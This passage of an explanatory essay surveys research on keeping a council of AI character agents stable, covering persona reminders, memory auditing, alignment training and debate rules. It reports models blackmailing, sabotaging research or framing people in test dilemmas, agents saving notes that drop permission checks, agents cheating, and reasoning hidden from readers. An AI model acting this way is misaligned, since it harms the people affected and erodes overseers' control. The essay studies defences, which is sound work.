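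| Reminder | First score | Last score | Reduction in rate of decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.5 | 7.6 | – |
| Two sentences, fixed schedule | 26.9 | 10.9 | 22% |
| Two sentences, after drift | 26.6 | 10.6 | 27% |
| Full description, fixed schedule | 26.3 | 13.2 | 35% |
| Full description, after drift | 26.2 | 12.9 | 38% |
| Specific instruction, after drift | 26.6 | 18.9 | 87% |

The percentages cover only the period after the second rating, because reminders couldn't have an effect before then. With specific instructions, the score fell by about eight points overall, but less than two points of that drop came after the second rating. Reminders from the start might therefore work better, but Leins and colleagues didn't test that.

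Waiting for drift before sending reminders was no better overall than sending them on a fixed schedule. It didn't reduce the number of reminders either, since the students who got fixed text usually needed four or five instead of three.

The effect also wore off quickly. The software showed each reminder to the student for one reply and then removed it. When the full description was shown on a fixed schedule, the score rose by an average of 0.8 points if there was a reminder between ratings and fell by 5.2 if there wasn't, although the second figure includes the steep early decline. A council's operator would probably do best to repeat the descriptions just before each vote.

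A fixed reminder only adds some text. Specific instructions also need a monitor and regular ratings, and Leins and colleagues didn't measure how much computing these take. Their best result may somewhat overstate the benefit, because the monitor used the same 18 symptoms that the judges scored.

The friend in these conversations was a sympathetic listener, so the experiment didn't test whether reminders keep the character steady when someone is trying to change it. In the games that Chang and colleagues ran with a malicious player, repeating the prompt made matters worse unless the software added reminders of kinder traits.

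### Checking what agents save

Reminders don't remove anything from an agent's saved notes, which can keep affecting its decisions long after the person who prompted them has left.

In *When Routine Chats Turn Toxic*, Xu, Du and colleagues (2026) tested whether this can happen without an attacker. They put agents running on OpenClaw, the program behind most Moltbook agents, through 24-turn conversations about everyday tasks, then checked how the agents' saved files had changed. They looked for agents that had turned a passing request into a permanent rule. For example, a user might say that one small purchase needs no confirmation, and the agent might note that no purchase ever needs confirmation.

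The researchers rated the changes to each file from 0 to 3 on each of three effects: the agent asking permission less, using tools more freely and acting with fewer checks. They averaged the three ratings, multiplied the average by 1, 2 or 3 depending on the file's importance, and added up the scores for all the files. A change to the main memory file rated 2, 1 and 0 would average 1, which is multiplied by 3 for a score of 3.

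For comparison, they added a single planted instruction to other copies of the conversations. The second column averages the four versions of this comparison. The last column covers both kinds of conversation with the best defence in place.

| Model | Routine conversation | With a planted instruction | With the best defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 4.52 | 4.40 | 0.06 |
| GPT-5.4 | 5.47 | 5.54 | 0.05 |
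| MiniMax M2.7 | 6.66 | 6.36 | 0.14 |
| Grok 4.20 | 3.90 | 4.46 | 0.03 |

The planted instruction made little difference on average, so the routine conversation probably accounts for most of the change. GPT-5.4 wrote these conversations around patterns such as the gradual loss of confirmation, so they aren't a random sample of daily life. Fifty conversations that started from real users' chats produced lower scores, but still some risky notes.

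The scores are also based only on what the files contained, not on what the agents did afterward. Seven people judged 40 of the changes, and the scoring caught 87% of the changes that most of the seven considered risky, but it often flagged harmless ones too. The researchers reset the files after each conversation, so the study can't show how notes would build up over months.

The defence, StateGuard, has other models read the new lines after each conversation and undo the ones they flag as risky. The best version, in which three models vote, cost less than $0.004 per conversation and missed 4% to 5% of the risky changes. A filter that looked for unusual wording missed at least 90%, presumably because the risky notes are worded like ordinary ones.

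StateGuard's main drawback is lost memory, because the best version also undid 49% to 61% of the harmless changes. Its near-zero harm scores are therefore less impressive than they look, since an agent that saved nothing would have a perfect score.

Xu and colleagues suggest asking the user to confirm doubtful notes instead of deleting them. That makes sense for a personal assistant, but on a council the user might be the resident whose influence the check is meant to catch. StateGuard's most specific instructions are about permissions and tools, so a note that the neighbours can't be trusted might pass unless the operator added a rule about hostility. It's unclear how well such a rule would work.

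### Training the model

An operator can also choose a model that its developer has trained to behave well under pressure. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) compared ways to train such models at Anthropic. In fictional dilemmas where Claude Sonnet 4 could reach a goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime, it did so 22% of the time.

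Training the model on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which the AI behaved well lowered the rate only to 15%. The rate fell to about 3% when the answers in the examples also reasoned about ethics, and to about 1% with nearly three times as much text.

The researchers then tried conversations in which a user faced the dilemma and the model gave advice. These achieved about the same result with one twenty-eighth of the text. Claude rewrote each answer in these conversations to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. The rate was 19% without this rewriting, which suggests that the quality of the reasoning mattered a great deal.

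The training on advice also generalised better. The model trained this way did best on a broader automated audit. Training on dilemmas similar to the test lowered the test score but didn't reduce misbehaviour on audits that the training hadn't targeted.

Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, is less optimistic. Writing for another Anthropic team seven months later, he said that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". The two accounts partly agree, since the drilling clearly didn't generalise. They disagree about how well the better methods generalise, though Kutasov and colleagues say they can't rule out harmful behaviour in situations they didn't test.

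Training against specific, measurable faults has had some success. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes how AI agents looked for ways to train ten faults, including sycophancy, out of models. The best methods also worked on a test left out of the training, in multi-turn audits, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. Each fault already had public tests to train against. To use this approach against slow drift toward conquest, someone would first have to build such a test.

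Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often in the sabotage dilemma when the story gave the AI a name other than Claude. A model playing Churchill on a council of famous characters might likewise follow its training less closely than it would under its own name.

### Rules for the debate

An operator can also change how the agents deliberate, without touching the model. Fadel and colleagues, who found that their groups of 25 agents often ended up all on one side, tried three ways to slow this down:

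- With private replies, each agent wrote down its own view before its public statement, and the software told it how far to rely on that view. This took four or five model calls per agent in each round.
- With role grounding, each agent first wrote a sentence about the issue from the viewpoint of its job. This needed no extra calls.
- With balanced arguments, the software removed names, merged near-identical arguments and brought back arguments from a side that had almost disappeared. Each agent answered at least twice, with the two sides in opposite orders.

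In the balanced version, an agent changed its position only if both answers moved it the same way, and then only by the smaller of the two moves. If one order moved Churchill two steps toward war and the other moved him one, he would move one step. If the other order moved him toward peace, he would stay where he was.

| Rule | Average round when the spread of views had halved | Groups classed as ending on one side (of 108) |
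|---|---|---|
| None | 2.8 | 53 |
| Private replies | 3.9 | 46 |
| Role grounding | 3.6 | 47 |
| Balanced arguments | 4.0 | 5 |

All three rules delayed the loss of variety by about a round, and none prevented it. Balanced arguments affected how the groups ended up much more than the rules did. However, the model that scored the agents' opinions also took part in the balanced-argument procedure, so the scores may have favoured that procedure. The agents also ran on small models, and none was told to keep pushing one position.

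Merging near-identical arguments is the part of the rule most relevant to a persistent resident, because the same argument sent ten times would then count once. But Fadel and colleagues tested the rule only as a whole, so the effect of merging alone is unknown.

They also recommend that agents vote before reading each other's views, because 62% to 69% of the groups' total loss of variety had occurred by the second round. They didn't test this recommendation. An early private vote could keep the other characters' views from influencing Gandhi, but it wouldn't protect him from the influence of a proposal's wording, which all 17 characters would have just read.

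The evidence for other sensible rules is weaker or indirect:

- **Limits on submissions.** The argument for these is arithmetic, not an experiment. In the averaging model, three persistent voices could win over a fairly susceptible council, while one could not. A limit only works if a resident can't register three times.
- **Mixed models.** Different models might not share the blind spots that Claudius and Seymour had in common. But Fadel and colleagues cite a comparison of more than 350 language models, which chose the same wrong answers far more often than chance, especially the more accurate ones. Those models weren't talking to each other, so it's unclear how much a mixed council would gain.
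- **A fresh context for each proposal.** The nearest test is Vaid's, in which fresh agents that had only an earlier agent's notes cheated much less than agents that were still in the same conversation.
- **Moderators.** The consensus-building moderator that Reza tested brought contrarian agents closer together without changing how confident they said they were. That could help a resident whose view is already spreading. Reza didn't test moderators like Fishkin's, who stop a few people from dominating.

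### The cost of being hard to move

If a few people can't sway a council, they also can't correct it when they are right. For example, if 16 characters think the reef belongs to the island and one resident has read the treaty under which it doesn't, a steady council would keep its mistaken belief.

Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld*, worked out when a correct minority can win over a group. In their model, an agent that disagrees with the majority it sees states the majority's answer anyway with probability c. If it does, it comes to believe that answer with probability a. Otherwise it says what it thinks, and open disagreement makes agents reconsider. The term γ measures how strongly reconsidering favours the right answer over the wrong one. A small correct minority grows if

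(1 − c) × γ > c × a

which means that c must be below γ / (γ + a). With γ = 0.6 and a = 0.5, the limit is about 0.55. If agents hide their disagreement 30% of the time, the left side is 0.42 and the right side 0.15, so the minority grows. At 70%, the figures are 0.18 and 0.35, and it dies out.

The researchers tested this with nine language models. Each agent had some of the clues, and the group had to combine them to find the answer. Telling agents to value cohesion made them hide disagreement more often, and discussion then helped them less. Telling them to answer honestly had the opposite effect. A "consensus protocol" like the one on Sensay's website could therefore make a council worse at correcting its mistakes.

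Of four models, only GPT-4o mini gained much when agents were required to always state their own view, because the other three seldom hid disagreement to begin with. Turning off reasoning improved the results of discussion, apparently because reasoning agents more often adopted the majority's answer privately as well as publicly.

This argument supports openness only when γ is positive. If a resident's false reports are more convincing than the truth, γ is negative and openness spreads the error. Honesty also lets a converted Churchill argue for a war, just as it lets Gandhi object to one. Many of a council's choices, such as how much risk to accept for a disputed reef, also have no correct answer to check against.

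Why agents change their positions therefore matters, as well as how easily they do. *From Process Loss to Assembly Bonus* (2026) reports that groups did better when agents conformed because of information from others, and worse when their conformity was harmful. Giving some agents the role of teacher made the discussion more rigid, though it didn't simply make those agents dominate. Discussion in a council with a president and a prime minister might become more rigid too.

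Pulipaka and colleagues found that models can sometimes tell information from pressure. An operator would want the characters to respond less to pressure but just as much to information. Rules that call for balanced arguments might help, but Fadel and colleagues point out that such rules could keep views varied merely by making agents less responsive, and they didn't measure the quality of the arguments.

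### A veto held by the residents

A human veto can catch what the other measures miss, but only if the people who hold it don't share the goals of the people steering the agents. In Anthropic's shop, the project's overseers, not the customers asking for discounts, put Seymour back in charge after the false election. Sensay's Human Override Assembly, however, would answer to the same residents who send in proposals.

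Voting could still stop a few residents from steering the council, because one resident can submit 50 proposals but should have only one vote. The protection depends on turnout and on checks against multiple registrations. If all 12,000 people who registered interest became residents and 2% of them voted, 121 people could decide a contest between two candidates. If most residents want the reef, nobody needs to steer the council, and only someone outside the electorate could use a veto to protect the neighbours.

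Reviewers who can't submit proposals would be more independent. They could put the same proposal to a second council, made up of fresh copies of the characters, and investigate any decision where the two councils differ. Reading the characters' written reasoning may be less useful than it used to be. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.
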